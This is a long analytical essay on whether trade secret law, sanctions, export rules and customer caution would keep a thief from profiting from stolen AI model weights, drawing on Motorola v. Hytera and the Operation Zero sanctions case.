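# Can law and closed markets stop a thief from selling stolen AI model weights?

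## The argument and its premises

Model weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between processing units in an AI model. Training is the long process of adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. When training ends, the weights stop changing and are stored in a file. Anyone who has that file, the matching software and enough computing power can run the model. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that the file for a model with a trillion weights is a few terabytes.

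Some companies publish their weights, but those with the strongest models mostly keep them secret and sell access over the internet, because the weights were expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The later GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*. A thief who copies the weights pays none of these costs, and neither does a firm or state that knowingly acquires the copy from the thief.

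*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, argues that theft would be a disaster for the developer, the company that trained the model. A competitor could serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the developer's advantage. The contrary argument is that law, sanctions and cautious customers would shut the thief out of every market where the developer earns money, leaving only countries where the developer sells nothing.

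The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a training run, because the run may never earn back its cost if others can steal and resell the model. For this reason, Jordan, in *Hot Take*, finds it puzzling that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single round. Better protection makes the investment more attractive, but *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that it may also give states more reason to race each other to advanced AI.

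### What the file gives a thief, and what it lacks

RAND lists only two things that a thief still needs after copying the weights. One is the architecture, the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is a fragment of a word; four of them make about three words.)

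The half-cent running cost adds up. After about 16 trillion tokens, a thief running GPT-4 would have spent as much on running it as OpenAI reportedly spent on training it. Roughly a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so that is around 12,000 words per person. Theft therefore saves a small operator nearly the whole cost of having such a model, but saves a mass-market operator a much smaller share.

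Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes the same point about where the industry is heading. If developers improve their models mainly by letting them compute longer on each question, running costs become most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading services, and the thief still has to pay them. Ord adds that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard has been falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a copy of a $78 million model saves its holder about $20 million in training a year later, and $5 million the year after. Ord's scenario assumes that training runs stay near the size of GPT-4's, but judging by the figure for GPT-5, they have not.

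The file also leaves out most of what a customer buys. Brundage points out that an AI system includes an interface, tools and techniques for getting better answers out of the weights. These can leak separately from the weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that in March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. That code did not include the model, just as stolen weights would not include the product software, customer accounts or support staff.

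The stolen file also doesn't contain the developer's next model. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made them, unless the model was trained on the developer's internal documents. The stolen copy therefore becomes outdated as the developer releases newer models. It also competes with free alternatives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best models with published weights are less than a year behind the best models with secret weights, so stolen weights give a buyer at most that much of a lead over what anyone can download.

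Unauthorized use of a model is different from possession of its weights. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had described as too dangerous to release. A developer can cut off that kind of access, but someone with a copy of the weights can keep running the model for as long as they have chips.

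According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a developer's weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. These leaks don't show what happens when a thief tries to sell a secret model in competition with its developer, so the evidence for and against the argument has to come from related cases.

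### Who would take the weights

How much the developer loses depends a good deal on what the taker wants.

A rival company wants something it can sell or use to improve its existing products. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports a warning from three US agencies that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against the leading American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to the file containing its weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) stresses this difference. The campaigns therefore show what rivals want but are little evidence of whether they would break in to get it. An established rival is still the taker best placed to do commercial damage on its own, because it already has engineers, chips and paying customers.

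A state may want the model for military or intelligence work, and that use would cost the developer few if any sales. Banerjee thinks a state's most valuable target would be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. But states also spy to help their industries, and Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, expect them to target AI companies for economic reasons too. A state that gives the stolen weights to a domestic company creates a rival to the developer, with free weights and official backing.

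Another possible thief is the criminal broker, who has no use for the model and wants to sell it for cash. Banerjee guesses that some governments might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but then doubts it, partly because free models are nearly as capable. The developer's loss depends on who buys the weights. Ladish and Heim consider ordinary cybercriminals a much more manageable threat than states, though they also mention a break-in at the chipmaker Nvidia that teenagers may have carried out.

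Finally, a thief might publish the weights so that everyone can have them. Losing the profits would not deter this thief, who expects none. Websites can remove copies, but people who have already downloaded the weights can repost them, and any company with spare chips can start selling access. The argument fits this case worst, because the businesses that profit from the theft may have no connection to the person who committed it.

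### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selling or using stolen weights is unlawful in Western markets, and the law reaches buyers and hosts as well as the thief.
2. Governments can add penalties that courts cannot, such as cutting a company off from US technology.
3. Customers will refuse the product, and so will the intermediaries a seller needs in order to reach them.
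4. The developer can detect the theft and prove it.
5. The markets left to the thief are ones that the developer does not serve.

Therefore the developer's commercial loss is small.

The argument as a whole has no known proponent, but parts of it are in print. Mondaq gives the US statutory definition of a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Closely guarded weights fit that definition well. Sokhansanj, who argues that distillation is *not* trade secret theft, names the statutes that would apply to actual theft: the Economic Espionage Act, the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Together they provide criminal penalties, civil remedies and sanctions, which are most of what premises 1 and 2 require in the US. Banerjee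 gives a version of premise 4. The claims about reluctant customers and leftover markets are mostly inferences from the rest of the argument.

The developer's total loss is the sum of its losses in three kinds of market. In a defended market, the developer sells and courts or regulators will act against the thief. In a contested market, the developer sells but enforcement is weak or uncertain. In a closed market, the developer does not sell, either by choice or because the law forbids it. The first four premises are meant to show that the loss in defended markets is close to zero, and in closed markets the developer has no current sales to lose. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that there are hardly any contested markets. That claim needs separate evidence, because American law gives only limited help abroad. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features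 Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, said of distillation in China that it would be "very challenging to address it through a U.S. court." Breaking in to copy a file is a clearer wrong than distillation, but the thief is no easier to reach.

The barriers in premises 1 to 3 all depend on premise 4. A court needs evidence that the defendant's model came from the plaintiff's file, an agency needs a company to name, and customers can't refuse a stolen model on those grounds if they haven't heard about the theft. The argument would be very strong if the barriers were independent. Suppose each one fails to stop a thief one time in five. With independent failures, a thief would get past all three less than 1 percent of the time. But if nobody can show where the model came from in three cases out of ten, all three barriers fail in those cases. The thief then gets through about 31 percent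 of the time overall, and making the barriers stronger barely changes that figure.

Courts require more proof of theft than banks or governments do. A bank might drop a supplier over a credible news story, and a government can act on intelligence that it never publishes. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, asks how a plaintiff could even plead that a particular stolen file contributed to a particular ability of a finished model, when the people who build these systems admit that they cannot fully explain them. This is less difficult when the thief runs the copied weights unchanged than when the thief has blended them into something else. The developer may also never learn of the theft, or may learn of it and keep quiet. Brundage notes that a hacked company may face no direct consequences if the public never finds out. Ladish and Heim observe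 that industrial espionage is especially attractive where violations are hard to detect or punish, so the thefts most likely to happen may be the ones for which premise 4 is weakest.

Two other dependencies matter less. Customers refuse stolen goods partly because they fear lawsuits and sanctions, so premise 3 depends largely on premises 1 and 2. Premise 5 describes what is left to the thief after being shut out of the defended markets, but the thief can still sell in those markets if the theft can't be proved.

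### The reason that needs no law

Banerjee's short post, which Banerjee says was written hastily, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists reasons someone might steal weights, and includes selling public access to the model mainly to dismiss it. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee allows an exception for a stolen model that is not yet on the market and offers better value than anything that is, but expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and underselling the thief. A footnote raises the possibility that corporate bureaucracy would slow this response. Banerjee adds that the developer could easily recognize its own model, for instance by training it to react to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspect service.

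The point about recognition belongs to premise 4. The point about chips and scale is purely economic and would hold even if no country had a trade secret statute, so it is a useful second support for the conclusion. It also directly answers Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness as if an adversary needed only the weights file to catch up. Aschenbrenner is more concerned with national power than with sales, but on sales Banerjee seems closer to the truth.

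The economic reason applies more to some thieves than to others. Russia is a convenient example for the argument, but a large cloud company or an established AI firm may have running costs close to the developer's. Ord's work supports Banerjee by showing how much a thief must still pay, but it also gives a reason to doubt the argument. If the main expense shifts from training to running models, the industry's economies of scale weaken and smaller sellers have more room.

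Banerjee's subject is the thief's profit, but the developer can also lose revenue when the thief earns nothing. Suppose a task costs the developer $1 to run and the thief $1.50, and the developer charges $3 to recover what it spent on training. The thief can offer $2 and make money. If the developer cuts its price to $1.40, the thief gives up, as Banerjee predicts, but the developer now collects 40 cents per task toward its training bill instead of $2. A thief who foresees this may never start, but a state that does not mind losing money may start anyway. To keep charging $3, the developer needs a way to remove the thief's offer from the market without undercutting it.

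## What trade secret law forbids, and whom it reaches

In the United States, the developer's main legal tool for stopping a thief from selling stolen weights is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a stolen secret sue in federal court. Congress added it to an older criminal law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, so the civil and criminal rules use the same definitions. No US court seems to have decided yet whether model weights are a trade secret, but they very probably are. The law's reach is less certain for companies and customers who never accessed the developer's servers, and for thieves who stay outside the country.

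### Do weights qualify?

The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* covers all forms of technical information, including programs and codes. The developer must also show that the weights were secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect them, and that their secrecy gives them economic value.

Secrecy is easy to show as long as the weights stay private. Customers of a hosted model see its answers but cannot work out the full set of weights from them. Economic value should also be easy to show when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer still has to prove it. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a company that lost a suit over customer lists and pricing data in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, because it had not shown that they qualified as trade secrets.

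A defendant is most likely to challenge the owner's protective measures, arguing that the theft itself proves the security was poor. But the measures only have to be reasonable, and courts have not always been strict about this. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let a claim over software code go ahead because the owner had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. The court ruled at the start of the case, before the owner had to prove anything. At trial, a developer that encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them should do well, while one that left the file open to every employee might lose.

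The plaintiff must also say exactly what the secret is. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed that Applied Predictive Technologies, a business analytics company, had described its 14 alleged secrets too generally, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). The same month, a federal court in California dismissed *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, which EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, calls one of the first cases to directly address AI technology as a trade secret. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI took "methodologies" for AI development that Trinidad had worked out in conversations with ChatGPT. Weights are much easier to specify because they are a file with fixed contents. The developer can identify that file by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one number in it changes.

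### Who is liable along the chain

The Act forbids misappropriation, which covers acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Acquiring the secret is unlawful for anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or electronic espionage. Disclosing or using it is unlawful for anyone who knows or has reason to know *at that time* that it came from or through a person who used such means. A holder can therefore be liable without ever having met the thief. An innocent holder can also become liable later, because the test applies again at each new use.

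Suppose a thief copies the weights and sells them to a shell company. The shell company rents servers from a cloud host and sells access to the model under a new name. A software vendor builds a contract-drafting tool on that access, and a law firm subscribes to the tool. The developer then finds out and writes to all of them, enclosing good evidence. The statute gives roughly these results:

| Link in the chain | Before the notice | After the notice |
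|---|---|---|
| Thief | Liable | Liable |
| Shell company | Liable, because its owners know the source | Liable |
| Cloud host | Normally not liable | Liable if it sells the model itself; arguable if it only rents out machines |
| Software vendor | Normally not liable | Liable if it runs its own copy; unsettled if it only buys access |
| End customer | Not liable | Liable if it runs its own copy; probably not if it only receives answers |

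The uncertain entries depend on the meaning of "use", which the Act does not define. In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), a case about stolen radio software, the Seventh Circuit read the word broadly to mean any exploitation of the secret that is likely to hurt its owner or enrich the defendant, including marketing goods that embody it. A host that bills by the hour for machines running stolen weights is making money from the weights. The host will answer that it cannot see what its customers run, and that the customers are the ones exploiting the weights.

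The vendor has a better defense. The Act covers a person whose "knowledge of the trade secret" came through a thief, and a vendor that sends in questions and gets back text doesn't know the weights. But it is marketing a product that depends entirely on them, so a court could rule either way. Liability seems far-fetched for a law firm that only reads the answers.

This uncertainty matters mainly when the host is abroad and ignores American courts. The vendor is then the nearest company that a US judge can control, but the case for holding it liable is the weakest of any business in the chain. If the host is in the United States, an order against it cuts off everyone downstream.

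A buyer can also have "reason to know" that weights were stolen without receiving notice. An experienced buyer might have it if an unknown company offers a model as good as the best on the market, at a third of the price, without explaining how it was trained. Press reports of a theft would give the buyer more reason to know. But a letter that merely asserts a theft may not be enough, and evidence that a product contains the stolen weights can be hard to get.

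A case between two AI developers shows how much the defendant's own conduct matters. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight employees left for OpenAI, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026). One of the people in the case had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, according to Beck Reed Riden. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

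By contrast, Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company, ended up owing $140 million in compensation and another $140 million in punitive damages. According to the Seventh Circuit, Tata belatedly discovered that one of its workers had improper access to a rival's files, and then took advantage of that access. Hiring people who have stolen something is therefore not enough for liability, but a company that learns about the theft and exploits it risks heavy damages. A letter from the developer with good evidence of the theft makes it much harder for the company to claim ignorance.

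Under the Act, an honest buyer's use of the model before it had reason to know of the theft is not misappropriation, so the buyer owes nothing for that use and keeps the revenue. It should also be able to keep the contracts, reports and code that the model has already written, though courts have not yet ruled on this for AI output. The buyer has no general right to keep running the model. In exceptional circumstances, where a ban would be unfair, a judge may allow continued use in return for a royalty, for no longer than the ban could have lasted. The uniform law that most US states have adopted gives the example of a buyer that committed itself before learning of the theft. A hospital that had built its records system around the model would have a decent case for continued use, but a reseller that could switch to another model in a week would not.

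The developer also has to sue within three years of the day it discovers the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If it keeps a theft quiet to avoid embarrassment, it may lose its claim.

### What a court can order

A court can order a seller to stop and require active steps to protect the secret, which for weights would presumably mean deleting every copy. Destroying a model is a fairly new remedy. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, the Federal Trade Commission has required it in privacy cases, and private plaintiffs have asked for it. The remedy is awkward when a defendant has trained its own model partly on someone else's secrets, because deletion also destroys legitimate work. Deleting a straight copy of the developer's weights doesn't raise that problem.

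In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also send federal officers to seize property without warning the defendant. Under the statute, as published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the developer must show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The defendant must also have used improper means, or conspired to, and must actually possess the material. In the chain above, the shell company is the wrongdoer but the host has the drives, so neither meets both conditions. Seizure therefore works better against a departing employee with a disk than against a file in a data center, and it does nothing about copies elsewhere.

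Money is the Act's heavier weapon. The plaintiff gets the largest of three sums:

- the profits that the defendant made from the theft;
- the plaintiff's own lost profits, plus any further gain to the defendant, such as research costs it avoided;
- a reasonable royalty.

If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount as punishment. A thief who avoided the $2 billion that GPT-5 reportedly cost could in principle owe $6 billion. The award might be much lower, because the Seventh Circuit counts avoided research costs only when the theft harmed the owner beyond its lost profits.

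The criminal provisions carry up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the offender intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The maximum fine for an organization can reach three times the secret's value to it, including what it saved on research. Buying or possessing the secret is also a crime, but only for someone who actually knows it is stolen. Prosecutors have used these provisions against AI theft. Quinn Emanuel cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who pasted source code into PDF files to get it past the company's security software. Prosecutors have also used criminal law against very large foreign companies. International Business Times' *Huawei Found Guilty In Major US Corporate Espionage And Iran Sanctions Case* (2026) reports that Huawei was convicted on 10 charges in November 2026, after a trial of more than two months. Prosecutors had accused the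 Chinese company of systematically obtaining American competitors' confidential technology.

### Motorola v. Hytera

The statute applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The leading case on how far the statute reaches abroad is Motorola's long lawsuit against Hytera, a radio maker based in Shenzhen, China.

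In 2007 Hytera was struggling to build digital two-way radios as good as Motorola's. Its chief executive recruited an engineer from Motorola's office in Malaysia by offering him shares later worth about $2.5 million, and two more engineers followed. Those two took more than 10,000 technical documents and the source code, and one of them was secretly on both payrolls at the time. Hytera's staff pasted parts of the code into its products and sometimes rewrote it to hide where it came from. The copying was still detectable, because small programming errors in Motorola's code appeared in the same places in Hytera's.

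From 2010 Hytera sold radios that worked just like Motorola's, in the United States and around the world. Motorola sued in 2017. In 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $543.7 million. On appeal, Hytera no longer denied the theft but argued that Motorola could not recover Hytera's profits on sales outside the United States under American law.

The Seventh Circuit disagreed on trade secrets. It held that Hytera had committed an act in furtherance of the offense by marketing the radios at American trade shows. One such act was enough for Motorola to recover for the whole operation, including foreign sales unrelated to the trade shows. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages.

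Hytera won on copyright. US copyright law covers foreign sales only if they result from an infringement inside the country, and Motorola could not prove one. It kept mirrored copies of its code on servers in several countries, and could not show that the engineers in Malaysia had downloaded it from the server in Illinois. The court sent the $136.3 million copyright award back for recalculation and expected it to fall to perhaps a tenth of that.

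A developer could use the trade secret ruling in much the same way. The statute probably covers a thief's worldwide sales of the stolen model if the thief advertised it to American customers or copied the file from a server in the United States. It might not cover a thief who took the file from a data center overseas and never approached an American customer, so the developer would need records showing where the file was taken from.

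The ruling is also disputed. Hytera (2025) argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that the word "offense" limits the overseas rule to crimes. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024), published on the Transnational Litigation Blog, found the decision hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. The Seventh Circuit believed it was the first federal appeals court to decide the point, and its rulings do not bind courts in California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic. But a federal trial court in California had already cited the Motorola trial judge's reasoning with approval.

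Hytera kept selling the radios after Motorola won in court. Motorola had asked for a worldwide ban on them, but the trial judge thought a ban too disruptive during the pandemic and ordered a royalty instead, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The royalty was $80.32 per radio, meant to take all of Hytera's profit. Hytera missed a first payment of about $49 million. In August 2023 a new judge held it in contempt and said the right response was to stop it from selling any two-way radios anywhere until it paid. Hytera paid within weeks.

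Meanwhile Hytera had launched a new line, the H-Series, which it said was redesigned "from the ground up." It also quietly asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that the new radios used none of Motorola's secrets, and Motorola learned of that case more than a year later. In August 2025 the American judge found that the H-Series was substantially the same product and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties plus $11.2 million in interest. The appeals judges seemed unsure about that finding at the hearing, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*, so it may not survive.

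By July 2026 Hytera had paid $232 million toward a judgment that had grown to $631.6 million with interest and fees, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2026). It had also paid $61 million in royalties on older radios and reported owing about $116 million on the H-Series. In a separate criminal case, a judge fined Hytera $50 million in March 2026. The judge put Motorola's lost profits at $214 million but ordered no restitution because Hytera's civil payments already covered them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois' *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Six of the seven employees prosecutors charged in 2021 have never appeared in court and still face arrest warrants.

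On those figures, Motorola has recovered roughly what it lost, which is better than people usually expect from suing a Chinese company. But the radios went on sale in 2010, and most of the money arrived in 2025 and 2026. Motorola could wait because a good radio design sells for a decade. A leading AI model may be less than a year ahead of what anyone can download for free, so its developer would collect damages long after the model had stopped being worth stealing. An early injunction would be worth far more to the developer, but Motorola failed to get one at trial. The Seventh Circuit has since told the trial court to reconsider whether to grant one.

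Hytera also had reasons to pay that a shell company would not have. It sold under its own name, had American subsidiaries and customers, and wanted to stay in business worldwide. Shao's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* reports the company's statement that it is expanding sales in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Motorola competes with Hytera globally, so the markets still open to Hytera are ones where its victim also sells.

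### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's equivalent is *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which each member state carries out through its own law. It protects information that specialists in the field do not generally know and cannot easily get. A collection can count as secret as a whole, or because of the exact way its parts fit together, even if people know some of the parts. That rule suits model weights, because the complete file is very valuable even though any single number in it is worthless. As in the United States, the secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. WIPO notes that the directive allows independent discovery and the study of a publicly available product, so asking a public model questions is not unlawful in itself.

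Unlike the American Act, the directive expressly prohibits making, offering, marketing, importing, exporting or storing "infringing goods" if the trader knew or ought to have known that someone had used the secret unlawfully. Goods infringe if their design, functioning, production or marketing benefits significantly from the stolen secret. A shop can therefore be liable for selling a device without having seen the secret inside it. This would close the gap that leaves the software vendor in the American chain out of reach, provided the vendor's product is a "good".

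A robot or phone containing stolen weights clearly counts as goods, and a downloaded program probably does too. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Software Incubator* (2021) that software supplied by download with a perpetual license counted as goods under the rules on commercial agents, and a court could borrow that reasoning. A subscription to a model on a distant server is much harder to classify as goods. The customer gets no copy and no permanent rights, and only questions and answers cross the border, so the subscription is more naturally called a service.

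Whether access to a model counts as a good hardly matters if the servers are in the EU, because running the model is itself a use of the secret. Courts can forbid that use as well as the sale of infringing goods, according to the European Parliament's summary. If the servers are outside the EU and a local company resells access, the developer would have to persuade a court either that access is a good or that the reseller is itself using the secret. Courts do not seem to have settled either point for AI models, so the developer's best targets would be products that contain the model.

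Honest buyers get similar treatment in the United States and Europe. A European court can let a buyer who neither knew nor should have known about the theft keep using the trade secret and pay compensation, if a ban would do disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner.

The United Kingdom put most of the directive into its own law in 2018 and kept those rules after leaving the EU. They operate alongside breach of confidence, a much older claim developed by judges. English courts have been willing to use these rules against foreign companies. In *Celgard v Shenzhen Senior* (2020), they let an American maker of battery material sue a Chinese rival that was supplying a UK customer, and barred further supplies in the meantime. But the rival's goods were physical, so the case offers little guidance on access to a model on a server in another country.

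### When the file becomes public

Trade secret law protects the weights because they are secret. If someone posts the file and it spreads, the owner will find it hard to argue that the people who could profit from it do not know it or cannot easily get it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court threw out an order against a man who had reposted code for unscrambling DVDs, because copies had spread across the internet and the code had probably ceased to be secret. The European wording may be even stricter, because information that is "readily accessible" to people in the field loses protection whether or not they have looked at it.

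In *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), a federal appeals court reasoned that publishing a secret should not protect the person who misappropriated it, even if the rest of the world may then be free to copy it. Under that reasoning, a rival could not steal the weights, leak them and then claim to be using public information. *Bunner* also left open the possibility that a secret survives a very brief or obscure posting, so a developer that gets the file removed within hours may keep its rights.

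This reply works against the thief and its partners, but it does little against a hosting company that downloads the file a month later along with everyone else. The developer could still sue the leaker for the full value of what it lost, but the leaker may be an individual with no money.

Copyright could substitute for trade secret law if it covers weights, but nobody knows whether it does. It survives publication, and it would make removal easier, because American law gives websites a strong incentive to take down material when a copyright owner complains and has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets. The doubt arises because American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system. Engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the settings, but an automatic process sets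 the numbers. The developer can argue that the engineers' choices amount to authorship, much as a photographer's do when a camera records the image. An opponent can reply that engineers can't predict any of the weights, whereas a photographer has a fair idea of what the picture will look like.

As long as the file remains secret, the developer can manage without copyright. Motorola's trade secret award survived on appeal but its copyright award did not, and only the trade secret award covered foreign sales. Uncertainty about whether copyright protects weights harms the developer only after a public leak. If courts then decide that weights have no human author, the developer will have little basis for suing companies that downloaded the file but had no part in the theft.

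## Sanctions, export rules, import bans and procurement bans

Lawsuits over stolen weights are slow and may not reach an American company that only buys access to the model from a host abroad. Governments can act without a lawsuit, and some of their measures reach that company, but the measures differ a lot in what they stop. The best known, the US Commerce Department's Entity List, limits what a listed company can buy from American suppliers but does not stop it from selling to Americans.

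| Measure | Who has to obey it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sanctions | US persons, and anyone acting in the United States | Buying from, paying or serving the named party | Sales to foreigners, if no American is involved |
| Entity List | Suppliers of goods and technology under US export rules | Shipments to the named party without a license | The party's own sales, including sales to Americans |
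| Export control on weights (withdrawn) | Anyone sending the weights abroad | Sending them without a license | Use of the weights inside the United States |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Suppliers and holders of advanced chips | Large-scale remote use by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Smaller-scale use, thieves based elsewhere, chips outside US control |
| Section 337 import ban | Importers | Physical goods at the border | Anything that arrives over the internet |
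| Procurement ban | Public agencies and their contractors | Purchases with public money | Private customers |

### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions freeze a party's property wherever Americans hold it, and forbid US persons to deal with the party. If the Treasury blocks the shell company in the earlier example, an American software vendor must immediately stop buying access to the stolen model. No court has to decide whether the vendor "used" the weights, because paying a blocked company is illegal whatever the payment is for. The Treasury can fine a vendor that did not know whom it was paying.

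The block also covers any company in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). So the thief can't sell through an ordinary subsidiary, but it can sell through a company whose ownership it hides, at least until investigators find out.

Two American legal instruments let the government freeze assets over stolen secrets. President Obama issued the older one, Executive Order 13694, in April 2015. Its original text, in the Federal Register (2015), covers companies abroad that receive or use trade secrets they know were taken by "cyber-enabled means". A January 2025 amendment, the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), extended this to other intellectual property and confidential business information. The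 Treasury could therefore act even if it were unclear whether the weights were a trade secret.

The U.S. Congress's newer instrument, the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), applies to foreign persons that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The method of theft doesn't matter, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so the Act covers an employee who walks out with a drive. The theft must also be likely to cause a significant threat to U.S. national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Steptoe says the test's meaning is uncertain but expects officials to apply it to AI. Theft of a leading model would probably meet it.

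When the President names a foreign company in a report to Congress, the President must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on it. These include freezing its assets, adding it to the Entity List, banning federal purchases from it and banning bank transfers. The Act also covers companies that gave the theft significant support, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. A director who faces frozen assets and a visa ban has a personal reason to ask where a new model came from. The Act expires in January 2030.

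The emergency powers law behind both instruments does not let the President restrict "informational materials" such as books and films, and this exemption may cover digital products. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked orders against TikTok. A thief's customers would seem to have a weak argument that it also covers a model's answers, because Treasury regulations exclude material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a model generates its answers on demand.

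### Operation Zero

The government first used the 2022 Act in February 2026, more than three years after it took effect. The case concerned hacking tools, but the thief was in much the same position as someone who has stolen model weights. He had secret digital files that his employer had paid to develop, and he needed a buyer.

Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. From 2022 to 2025 he stole at least eight zero-day exploits (techniques that use software flaws that have no patch) and sold them to Operation Zero, a broker in St. Petersburg whose customers include the Russian government. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office,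 District of Columbia).

Trenchant was slow to discover that Williams was the thief. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. Williams had removed anything from the files that pointed to him or the company, and he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI first interviewed him. He confessed in August 2025, when agents showed him their evidence.

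On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates (U.S. State Department, *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*, 2026). The Treasury sanctioned the same three under Executive Order 13694, along with four associated people and companies. Of the sanctions available under the 2022 Act, the State Department chose blocking, a cap on loans from US banks, and bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment, but not placement on the Entity List.

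The case supports premise 2 in one respect. By sanctioning Operation Zero, which did not break into anything, the government showed that it will punish a company for buying stolen secrets from an insider. But the sanctions came 16 months after Trenchant learned of the leak, when prosecutors already had a guilty plea. Sanctions that slow would come after a leading AI model had lost most of its lead over free ones.

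The sanctions also came too late to stop the files from spreading. Operation Zero had already resold some of the tools to at least one other unauthorized user, and Williams had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* relays a TechCrunch report about Coruna, a hacking toolkit that former employees said Trenchant had partly developed. Russian government spies used it against Ukrainians, and Chinese criminals later used it to steal money. Nobody has shown that Coruna spread because of Williams, but it is a fair example of how far such files can travel.

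The State Department believes that Zelenyuk founded his second company to do business in Asia and the Middle East, and partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. This suggests that a seller who expects trouble in the West will go to those regions, where American AI developers also have customers.

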